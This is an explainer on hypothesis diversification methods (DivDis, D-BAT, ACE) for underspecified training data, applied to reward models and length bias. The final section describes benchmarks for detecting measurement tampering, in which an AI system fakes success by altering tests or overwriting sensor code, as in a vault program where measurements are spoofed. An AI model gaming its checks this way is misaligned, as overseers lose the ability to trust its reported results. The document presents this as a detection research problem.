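# Training diverse hypotheses on large pretrained language models and reward models

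## Ambiguous training data, pretrained models and reward models

Hypothesis diversification is a way of training machine-learning models on data that fits more than one rule. The designer trains several models to fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs. Where their answers differ, the training data probably does not determine the right answer, and a person can supply it with a label or a correction. Large language models are expensive to train, so the several models usually share a single pretrained model.

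Preference data, which developers use to teach language models which answers people like, is a good example of the problem. Each item holds a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer won. Suppose the better answer in every item is also the longer one, which is plausible because thorough answers to hard questions tend to be long. A model that learns to reward quality will pick the winner every time, and so will a model that learns to reward length, so the data doesn't rule out either rule. The two models disagree only when the shorter answer is better, such as when someone asks for the capital of France and one answer is "Paris" while the other is four paragraphs wrongly arguing for Lyon.

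In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three preference datasets. The rate was 55.7% in a set of human judgements on long answers to questions, 59.6% in a set built from votes on technical answers, and 63.1% in a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so length alone is a weak rule. Reward models trained on these datasets still relied on it heavily. Among several answers to the same prompt, the correlation between a model's score and the answer's length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. In most training pairs, the models barely favored either answer. When they confidently favored one, rightly or wrongly, it was mostly the longer one.

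Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often barely changed the correlation with length in the dialogue set, from 0.67 to 0.62. In the question-answering set the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, not much better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues also point out that length is not simply an error to remove, because a longer answer may carry more information.

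Developers have since curated their data against length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a padded version of the correct one (477). All five models showed a length-related bias. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

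### The rules that fit

Training data is *underspecified* when several rules fit it equally well but give different answers on other inputs. A *hypothesis* is a learned function that fits the training data. The *intended concept* is the rule the designers want the model to learn, which here is quality. A *proxy* is another rule, here length, that matches the intended concept on the training data but not everywhere.

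The definition requires that the data leave the question open. If the people who compared the answers like padding for its own sake, the comparisons favour length, and the best-fitting model will reward it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a similar failure in a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information that the photograph lacked, so the most accurate predictor on those photographs had to use it. Retraining the classifier would reproduce the fault. Under underspecification, by contrast, a good predictor fits the data as well as any other, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Preference data probably has both problems, and training diverse hypotheses helps only where the data is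 ambiguous.

The functions that fit form a set, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write as

F_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

F is the set of functions the model can represent, L(f) is the risk of f, meaning its average loss over the training distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. Ordinary training returns one function from this near-optimal set, while diversification tries to return several that are far apart.

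The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on held-out data. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the length rule, because the held-out pairs come from the same distribution and the longer answer wins there too. If two classifiers each err on at most a share ε of inputs, they disagree on at most 2ε of inputs, since they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. With ε at 1%, both classifiers score at least 99% and disagree on at most two pairs in a hundred.

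Preference models are a less clear-cut case because their accuracy rarely comes near 99%. Two models that each err on 30% of pairs could disagree on as many as 60% of them, so differences can appear even in held-out data. But their accuracy is still the same, so a developer can't use it to choose between them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found similar accuracy among 25 preference models that differed only in random seeds. On a summarisation task, models of the largest of the three sizes tested averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models diverged when scoring text from outside that distribution.

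More data of the same kind does not resolve this ambiguity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many scoring functions explain the same preferences whatever the sample size. It also proves that a fixed benchmark may not reveal whether a bias repair worked. A developer who tries to remove a length bias may succeed, shift the model's reliance to another feature, or overshoot and lower true quality. All three outcomes can produce identical benchmark scores, even if the benchmark's makers know the true quality of every answer. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a small language model's answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

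Labelling an input on which the rules disagree shows which rule is right. Lee and colleagues use the example of a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert shows whether the classifier should go by the animal or the background. The hard part is knowing which photograph to ask for, and a set of disagreeing hypotheses helps identify it.

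### Pretrained models, features and heads

In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a large language model, developers train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably stop once it has given an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large Llama model that had to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. *Fine-tuning* makes such a model more useful by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

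Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique in Lambert's title, has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a *reward model*, which scores how good a response is. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model therefore scores responses that no person has compared. If it has learned to give longer responses higher scores, the policy will learn to write longer responses.

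Most reward models are themselves adapted language models. As a pretrained network reads a prompt and a response, it computes a long vector of numbers at every position in the text. These vectors are its features. In the simple design that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the reward model takes the vector at the last position, h(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and maps it to one number:

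r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The vector w is the *head*, a small trainable layer that turns shared features into a prediction or a reward. In a network with billions of weights, w may have only a few thousand. If the developer trains only w, the head works on *frozen features*. This takes very little compute, but the head can only reweight features the pretrained model already computes. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and takes much more compute. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) is an intermediate option that trains a small change to the pretrained weights.

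An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, and each model in it is a *member*. Training one full-sized language model is already expensive, and training an ensemble of them multiplies the cost. According to the survey of the field in *RewardUQ* (2026), many researchers therefore use one pretrained model and train only lightweight members on top of it, such as linear heads, small multi-layer heads or low-rank adapters.

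### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. To get from comparisons to scores, reward modelling normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability is 1/2 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded wins as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(winner beats loser).

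Suppose a careful reader would rate answers from 1 to 5. Under one hypothesis, the reward is 0.4 times that rating, and under another, it is the number of words divided by 100. In the training pair, answer A has a rating of 4 and 200 words, and answer B has a rating of 2 and 120 words. In the new pair, A is a correct 80-word answer with a rating of 5, and B is a wrong, padded 300-word answer with a rating of 1.

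| Pair | Hypothesis | Reward for A | Reward for B | Gap | P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Quality | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Training | Length | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| New | Quality | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| New | Length | 0.8 | 3.0 | −2.2 | 0.10 |

If A is labeled the winner of the training pair, both hypotheses have the same loss, −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, so the training signal does not distinguish between them. On the new pair, one hypothesis assigns a fairly high probability to the correct answer winning, and the other assigns an even higher probability to it losing.

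The formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt changes no probability. Two members may score the same response 1 and 6 and still agree about every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this makes a median or minimum across members meaningless, and they add a small training term that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models built on the same small pretrained model and trained on the same preference data. Their scores varied substantially, and a check on the differences showed that constant offsets did not explain all of the variation.

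### Why different seeds often find the same rule

The obvious way to get several hypotheses is to repeat the same training with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. But when two rules both fit the training data, the runs often all learn the easier one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone. Their performance collapsed when the digits were shuffled between images, but did not change when the vehicles were shuffled. A network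 that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy, so the other networks could have used them too. On synthetic data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time even when harder features were always right. Ensembles of independently trained networks also relied exclusively on the simplest feature.

Pretrained language models behave less uniformly than these networks, which were trained from scratch on artificial data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs were also tested on sentence pairs that share their words but not their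 meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

Changing the seed produces some variety, but average accuracy on those swaps was 19%, where guessing would give 50%, so most runs were still treating shared words as proof. On a related set of misleading examples, in which the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first, the best of the 100 runs scored 14%. Changing the seed was far more likely to alter how strongly a run relied on the shortcut than to remove that reliance. Length seems to be a similar shortcut for reward models, because it is much easier to detect than correctness.

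The practical question is whether low-compute ensemble members built on one shared model can learn different rules, rather than stronger and weaker versions of the same rule. The main tool is a diversity loss, a training term that pushes members to differ, usually on unlabelled inputs. The other question is what it would mean if the members agreed. In McCoy and colleagues' ordinary test data, all 100 runs got the same 526 of 9,815 items wrong, though a few of those items are arguably mislabelled. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every member of a reward-model ensemble gave a high score to a long-winded reply that failed to address the user's request, so a developer who took their agreement as a sign of quality would have rewarded padding.

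## What it means for two hypotheses to differ, and how to train for it

A diversity loss needs a definition of difference. Comparing weights works poorly, because two networks can have very different weights and still give the same output for every input, so most methods compare outputs. Every network must fit the training data, so their outputs have to match there. The methods therefore compare outputs on *target data*, which are unlabelled inputs unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that although the set of functions that fit the training data is huge, their outputs on a finite list of inputs are easy to compare, and the designer can choose inputs on which differences matter.

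The methods below share one overall objective:

total loss = (each member's loss on the training data) + α × (diversity loss on the target data)

The weight α sets how much accuracy the members may give up to differ. How much they should differ depends on the target data. The *mix rate* is the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts, such as quality and length, give different answers. At a mix rate of zero, the target data can't separate the concepts any better than the training data can. (Some papers instead report the "spurious ratio", which for two concepts is one minus the mix rate.) Designers rarely know the mix rate because measuring it requires labels for both concepts. Each diversity loss builds in a different assumption about it.

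### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis is the method that Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. One network computes features, and two or more heads turn them into class probabilities. The diversity loss is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I(f₁; f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p₁(a) p₂(b) ) ], summed over all answers a and b

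Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which head 1 answers a and head 2 answers b, and p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head alone. The mutual information is zero when the answers are statistically independent.

Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads independent, rather than make them disagree as often as possible, because heads that always disagree can still compute the same feature. Suppose one head always prefers the longer response and another always prefers the shorter one. They disagree on every pair, but both compute the difference in length and differ only in the final sign. One head's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as that of two identical heads.

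Independence has a trivial solution, though. A head that gives every target input the same class reveals nothing about any other head. DivDis therefore adds a term for each head's label balance:

R(f) = Σ p_f(a) log [ p_f(a) / p(a) ], summed over all answers a

The designer sets p(a), the expected share of each class, usually to match the training data. The full objective is the sum of the heads' classification losses, λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads, and λ₂ times each head's balance term.

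The published code allows another trivial solution, because nothing in the objective requires a head to make confident predictions on target data. The code multiplies the heads' probabilities on each input and averages the products over the batch, which keeps the loss differentiable. A head that assigns 50% to each class on every target input therefore has zero mutual information with every other head, and its predictions are perfectly balanced.

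Training and selection go as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
2. Compute every head's classification loss on the training batch, and the mutual information and balance terms on the target batch.
3. Update the shared network and the heads, and repeat until training converges.
4. Rank the target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and ask a person to label the most disputed ones (16 by default).
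5. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

Selection can be very cheap. On the joined images of digits and vehicles from the simplicity-bias experiments, a single label on a disputed input was enough to find the better head, while randomly chosen inputs took up to 32 labels. Lee and colleagues also derive how many random labels guarantee the right choice. With N heads, a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up, and a tolerated failure probability of δ, the number is

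m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, m is 36. Using twenty heads would raise m only to 54, but keeping two heads and narrowing the gap to 0.1 would raise it to 877.

Good selection can't replace the diversity loss. One test of DivDis used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and in training every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two independently trained members scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised that only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify by the bird. DivDis, which trains with the diversity loss, scored 82.4%.

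### D-BAT: opposite answers

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss on target data of a model that fits the training data. This loss can't be measured directly because the target data has no labels. But if the intended concept is one of the rules that fit the training data, the loss can't be larger than the model's disagreement with whichever of those rules differs from it most on the target data. The paper's method, D-BAT, approximates that rule by training a second model to fit the training data and contradict the first model as much as possible on the target data.

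For a target input and two classes, the diversity loss is

A = −ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

The bracketed term is the probability that the two models disagree if each samples its answer from its predicted probabilities. When both models assign 90% to the same class, the term is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. When they assign 90% to opposite classes, the term is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. For tasks with more than two classes, D-BAT keeps one model's top class and combines all the others into a single second class.

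D-BAT trains the first model normally, freezes it, and then trains the second with the extra loss, because Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both together was unstable. The models are separate networks, so each new one requires another training run, whereas DivDis trains all its heads in a single run.

"Agree to Disagree" proves that D-BAT works in a simple setting where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly and the first model uses only colour. The second model learns shape, provided the target data contains combinations of colour and shape missing from the training data. In a matching experiment, the colour of every training digit identified the digit. With random colours at test time, an ordinary model scored 12.3%, barely above guessing, and the better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%.

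The exact opposite of the first model would have the lowest possible loss on the target data. Only the loss on the training data penalizes it, because the opposite of a rule that fits that data is wrong on all of it. This protection fails if a model can distinguish the two datasets. The model could then apply a length rule to inputs that resemble the training data and reverse it on everything else, without learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that a bad choice of target data can introduce its own shortcut.

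### ACE: confident disagreement on selected inputs

ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, asks for disagreement on only part of the target data. Its developers are Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The designer supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, and for two heads each update then works like this:

1. For every target input, compute p₁(0) p₂(1), the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1. Compute p₁(1) p₂(0) for the reverse.
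2. Pick the k inputs with the highest value of the first product, and the k inputs with the highest value of the reverse. With a bound of 10% and a batch of 64, k is 3.
3. Treat those disagreements as if they were true labels ("pseudo-labels"). Where head 1 leans towards 0 and head 2 towards 1, train both further in those directions, and do the same for the reverse group.
4. Leave every other target input out of the diversity loss.

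Written out, with T₀₁ and T₁₀ for the two groups of selected inputs, the loss is

L = (1/k) Σ over T₀₁ of [ −ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1) ] + (1/k) Σ over T₁₀ of [ −ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0) ]

The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads' early, partly random disagreements have less influence. A variant ranks the two kinds of disagreement together when they are unlikely to be equally common.

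ACE amplifies differences that the heads already have. If the heads were instead identical, each product would be largest on inputs where their shared prediction was closest to 50%. When the heads mix two features, those are probably the inputs on which the features conflict, so the heads should disagree there. But if the heads rely confidently on one feature, the inputs closest to 50% may just be blurry or odd.

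The pseudo-labels also push the heads towards confident answers, so a head can no longer satisfy the training objective by staying undecided. Daniels and colleagues expect confident heads to match human concepts better, because they assume that the boundaries of such concepts fall where there are few examples.

### A worked example with 100 target inputs

Take two heads that each answer 0 on 50 of 100 target inputs and 1 on the other 50. If they agree on 90 inputs, the four combinations of answers have shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Independent heads would have 0.25 in each. The mutual information, in bits, is

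0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement. The D-BAT and ACE columns assume that each head is 99% confident in every answer, and ACE's lower bound is 10%.

| Inputs on which the heads agree | Mutual information (bits) | D-BAT loss | ACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.92 | 9.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
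| 90 | 0.53 | 3.53 | 0.04 |

Suppose that quality and length conflict on only 10 of the 100 inputs, and that one head has learned quality perfectly and the other has learned length perfectly. This is the ideal outcome, and it corresponds to the 90 row, but both DivDis and D-BAT penalise it.

If one head predicts from length, DivDis's loss pushes the other to differ from it on 50 of the 100 inputs. Quality differs from length on only 10, so the second head must get at least 40 wrong. D-BAT's loss is lowest when the heads differ on all 100, and then the second head gets 90 wrong. In practice, the training data limits this somewhat, because a head can't easily be wrong on target inputs that closely resemble training inputs.

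ACE doesn't push the heads away from the ideal pair. Its loss only rules out pairs that disagree too little. The loss is the same whether the heads disagree on 10 inputs, 50 or 100, so it can't be used to identify which of those pairs is correct.

### Performance at different mix rates

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis and D-BAT at different mix rates in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). Their Proposition 1 concerns points in a square. The training points lie only in the upper-left quarter (class 0) and the lower-right quarter (class 1). They fit both the intended concept, that class 1 is the right half, and the proxy, that class 1 is the bottom half. The first hypothesis has learned the proxy, and the second can have any straight boundary through the centre.

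| Mix rate | Second hypothesis with D-BAT's loss | Second hypothesis with DivDis's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intended concept | A diagonal, halfway between the two rules |
| 0.5 | The proxy reversed, which gets every training point wrong | The intended concept |

As the mix rate falls from 1 to 0.5, DivDis's boundary rotates steadily from the diagonal to the correct vertical line. The proof assumes fully confident answers and a second hypothesis trained after the first, unlike ordinary DivDis. When Benoit and colleagues trained both heads together, they also found the intended concept at a mix rate of 0.5 but not at 1.

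The same pattern appeared on the joined images of digits and vehicles. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points at other mix rates. Tuning α separately for each mix rate did not recover the lost accuracy.

Those results came from artificial images and a small network. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the intended concept and gender the proxy, the choice of loss mattered much less. D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 1, scoring 84.6% compared with 82.8% at 0.5. The sequential version of DivDis again did best at 0.5, scoring 86.1% compared with 84.8% at 1. At a mix rate of zero, their scores fell to 74.6% and 73.2% respectively. Having some target inputs on which the concepts conflict therefore mattered far more than matching the loss to the mix rate.

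Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on six datasets, one of which was text. They scored each pair of heads on both concepts, so a method got full credit only if it learned both the intended concept and the proxy. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis again peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0.

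They also prove when the correct pair of concepts has the lowest possible diversity loss. For D-BAT, the mix rate must be exactly 1. For ACE, the bound must not exceed the true rate of either kind of disagreement. For DivDis, the mix rate must equal the rate at which independent answers would differ, which is 0.5 only when at least one of the concepts splits the data evenly. If each concept applies to 10% of inputs, independent answers differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of them. These conditions are necessary but don't guarantee that training finds the correct pair. Ordinary training with no diversity loss also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, since the pair fits the training data perfectly, yet it doesn't find the pair.

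Preference data seldom has a perfect proxy, so a test with an imperfect proxy is closer to the reward-model problem. Daniels and colleagues ran such a test on the original bird photographs, which include some waterbirds on land backgrounds and some landbirds on water backgrounds.

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Worst combination, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
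| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The D-BAT row probably understates the method's performance, since Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% on the same benchmark. Daniels and colleagues tuned the loss weights without target labels, and their weights for D-BAT were between 0.01 and 0.3, mostly well above the 0.0001 to 0.01 that its developers had found effective. The gap between the two ACE rows suggests that the choice of bound matters, although the weight on the diversity loss also differed (8 with the lower bound and 3 with the higher).

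Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is sensitive to its bound. A bound above the true mix rate forces heads to disagree where the concepts agree, so they propose training with a range of bounds and choosing the highest one before the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse. This signal was strong on artificial images and moderate on real ones. But the method takes many training runs, and they set its cut-off using knowledge of the true mix rate. The other limitation they name, which DivDis and D-BAT share, is that heads can disagree because of some irrelevant feature and still fit the training data.

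### Whether more hypotheses help

Two heads may both miss the intended concept, and Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training up to five. On the bird photographs with a perfect proxy, the best D-BAT hypothesis scored 57.1% on the worst combination whether there were two, three, four or five hypotheses. The best DivDis head scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and DivDis got worse with 64.

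Lee and colleagues had found some benefit from extra heads on a task where each input joined four small pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. On the hardest picture, a vehicle or other object, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4% (guessing would give 50%). The results are compatible if extra heads help only when the data contains extra features that the network can easily learn. The bird photographs had one known proxy, so there was no obvious third rule for a third head to learn.

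Benoit and colleagues also prove, in Proposition 2, that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate hypothesis. For example, if the correct answer is 1 on all four target inputs, there are six hypotheses that answer 1 on exactly two inputs and one that always answers 0. Any two of these seven hypotheses agree on at most two inputs, and none gets more than two right. For 128 inputs, the same construction gives 255 hypotheses whose accuracy and pairwise agreement are at most 50%. Diversity training succeeds only because networks learn some functions much more readily than others, so its results also depend on the architecture and pretraining.

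Ensemble members can also be compared by their input gradients. An input gradient measures how a model's loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so two members with different gradients are sensitive to different parts. Damien Teney and colleagues had earlier developed a method that penalises similar gradients, and Lee and colleagues compared this method with DivDis on the four-picture task. With 16 separate networks, the gradient method found all four features to some degree. When the networks shared weights, it found only the easiest picture and scored about 50% on the rest, which is discouraging for ensembles built on one language model.

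Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, had more success with sharing weights. They adapted image classifiers to unlabelled, corrupted photographs by training several copies of the normalisation layers and freezing everything else. Training the copies to have different input gradients helped more than training them to make different predictions. But they mostly measured accuracy on the corrupted photographs, not whether each copy had learned a recognisable concept.

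### From classes to preferences

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all work on classifiers, but a reward model returns a single number instead of class probabilities. The natural substitute is the Bradley-Terry probability that one response beats another, computed from each member's own rewards. This can replace the class probability in all three diversity losses, and each member would still fit the training data through the usual comparison loss. Nobody appears to have tested this on reward models with any of the three losses, so the rest of this discussion is a derivation without experimental support.

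The diversity loss should compare members on pairs of responses to the same prompt rather than on raw scores, because adding a constant to one member's scores could move them far from another's without changing any preference.

Label balance also means something different for preference pairs, because which response counts as A is arbitrary. If the designer puts every pair into the batch in both orders, a member that gives 0.8 in one order gives 0.2 in the other, so its average is always one half. DivDis's balance term then has no effect, and its ideal mix rate is 0.5. An undecided head is still a problem, because a reward model that scores both responses equally in every target pair would have zero mutual information with any other.

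For length, a mix rate near 0.5 may be realistic. In the three preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the longer answer lost between 37% and 44% of the time. If the recorded choices reflect quality, that is the mix rate on ordinary pairs. Subtler proxies, such as a confident tone, might conflict with quality much less often, and DivDis would then make the members disagree too often.

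D-BAT looks like a poor fit for reward models because its loss on target pairs is lowest when the second member reverses the first member's ranking of every pair. If the first member is mostly right, the second would then give its highest rewards to the worst responses.

ACE carries over more easily because it leaves most pairs alone, but its pseudo-labels would need a limit. A preference probability reaches 1 only when the reward gap is infinite, so training towards 1 keeps widening the gap. There are also pairs where neither response is clearly better. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) argues that language models often face cases where users legitimately disagree, and adds a margin to the comparison loss to reflect how strongly a group of annotators prefers one response. A simple alternative for ACE, also untested, would be a pseudo-label of 0.8 instead of 1, which corresponds to a reward gap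 of about 1.4.

Fitting the training data constrains models less with preferences than it did with birds. Reward models often get about 30% of held-out comparisons wrong, so a member can differ from the others just by making different mistakes on ordinary pairs. A designer would have to check held-out accuracy at each value of α and reject values that lower it.

Selecting a member by labelling disputed pairs would work as in DivDis, but the labels would be noisier. If annotators pick the worse response a quarter of the time, the measured gap between two members' error rates is half the true gap. In the formula for m, halving Δ quadruples the number of labels, so the earlier example with a true gap of 0.5 would need 141 labels instead of 36.

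### Where the target texts would come from

The obvious way to get unlabelled pairs is to sample two responses from the policy to each of many new prompts. The reward model will have to score these texts, so disagreements on them matter. But the policy changes as it trains, and pairs sampled at the start may not contain the padding or flattery that it learns later. The designer would probably have to sample new pairs and update the members during training, and none of the three methods has been tested under those conditions.

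The designer can also write pairs in which known proxies conflict with quality, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. This raises the mix rate, but only for proxies the designer has thought of. The designer often knows which response in such a pair is better, and could add the labelled pair to the training data instead.

Unlabelled text from other sources is easy to get, but it may not match the text the model is tested on. Pagliardini and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mismatch in images. Their tumour classifier scored 80.3% with ordinary training, 93.1% when the target images came from the test hospital, and 88.8% when they came from a different hospital. On the joined images of digits and vehicles, ordinary training scored 50.0% and matched target data scored 73.3%, but replacing the vehicles in the target data with frogs, cats and other objects reduced the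 score to 58.0%. Mismatched target data still improved on ordinary training in both cases, but on the joined images it lost most of the gain.

Using text from different sources also makes it easier for a model to tell the two datasets apart. If people wrote the training responses and a language model wrote the target responses, a member could learn to reverse its preferences on text that seems machine-written. The members would then disagree on nearly all the target pairs without having learned a second idea of quality. Taking both sets of responses from the same models and kinds of prompts should reduce this risk, though it probably also lowers the mix rate.

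## Tests of disagreement training on language models

Experimenters have tested both DivDis and ACE on text for which they knew the right answers. In the first tests, they removed data so that a shortcut always gave the right answer in what remained. A later test measured whether a language model could tell real successes from faked ones.

### Negative words as a shortcut

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. (McCoy and colleagues trained their 100 BERT models on the same kind of task.) Contradictions contain the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often, so a model can use those words as a shortcut.

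Lee and colleagues made MultiNLI-CC, for "complete correlation", by removing the MultiNLI training examples that break the shortcut. The unlabelled target data still had every combination of label and negative word. They trained two heads with the DivDis loss and used 16 target labels to choose between them. The last column below gives each method's accuracy on the combination it handled worst.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
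|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 53.2% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 80.0% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 79.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis without the balance term | 80.3% | 67.6% |
| DivDis | 79.9% | 71.5% |

JTT ("just train twice") trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong, and Group DRO concentrates on the combination with the highest loss. DivDis was no better than either on average, but far better on the worst combination.

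The comparison favours DivDis, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. JTT and Group DRO need some training examples in which the shortcut fails, and here there were none. Unlike DivDis, neither method uses unlabelled target data. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses the 16 labels for fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues made that comparison on photographs but not on text. On photographs, DivDis with 4 labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128.

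Daniels and colleagues simplified the task to two classes, contradiction or not. In their training data, every contradiction contains a negative word and no other pair does. They put two heads on a shared BERT model for every method except D-BAT, which used a separate BERT for each hypothesis.

Negative words are rare in the target data, so one kind of disagreement is much more common than the other. At a mix rate of 0.5, contradictions without a negative word make up 47% of the pairs, and non-contradictions with one make up only 3%. Using ACE with a bound of 0.5 and equal numbers of both kinds would require 25% of each, about eight times the actual share of the rarer kind. Daniels and colleagues therefore used the variant that ranks both kinds together. With that variant and a bound of 0.5, ACE roughly matched or beat the other methods on the worst combination across mix rates, both here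 and on the bird and celebrity photographs.

Researchers weighted the DivDis loss more heavily for text than for images. Lee and colleagues used a weight of 1,000 on MultiNLI-CC and 10 on the matching image tasks. Daniels and colleagues, who tuned DivDis separately, chose 64 for text and between 1 and 6 for everything else. Anyone moving DivDis from images to language models would probably have to tune the weight again.

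### Faked measurements

People often can't check directly whether an AI system has done a hard task, so they rely on measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system could make the measurements look good without doing the task, for example by altering the tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying this problem.

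Each dataset has a trusted part and an untrusted part. The trusted inputs are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements there always match the real outcome. The untrusted inputs are harder, and some involve tampering, but the detector gets no labels for the real outcome. When every measurement for an untrusted input is positive, the detector has to tell whether the outcome happened (a *real positive*) or not (a *fake positive*).

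This data is underspecified in the sense used for preference pairs, because the intended concept ("the outcome happened") and the proxy ("every measurement will be positive") both fit the trusted inputs perfectly.

In the first dataset, each input is a short Python program about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A "protector" acts on the vault, then a "robber" does. Three measurements follow: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector overwrites the code behind the shine and printed-contents measurements, then the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The model receives the program but not the measured values, so it has to work out what the code does.

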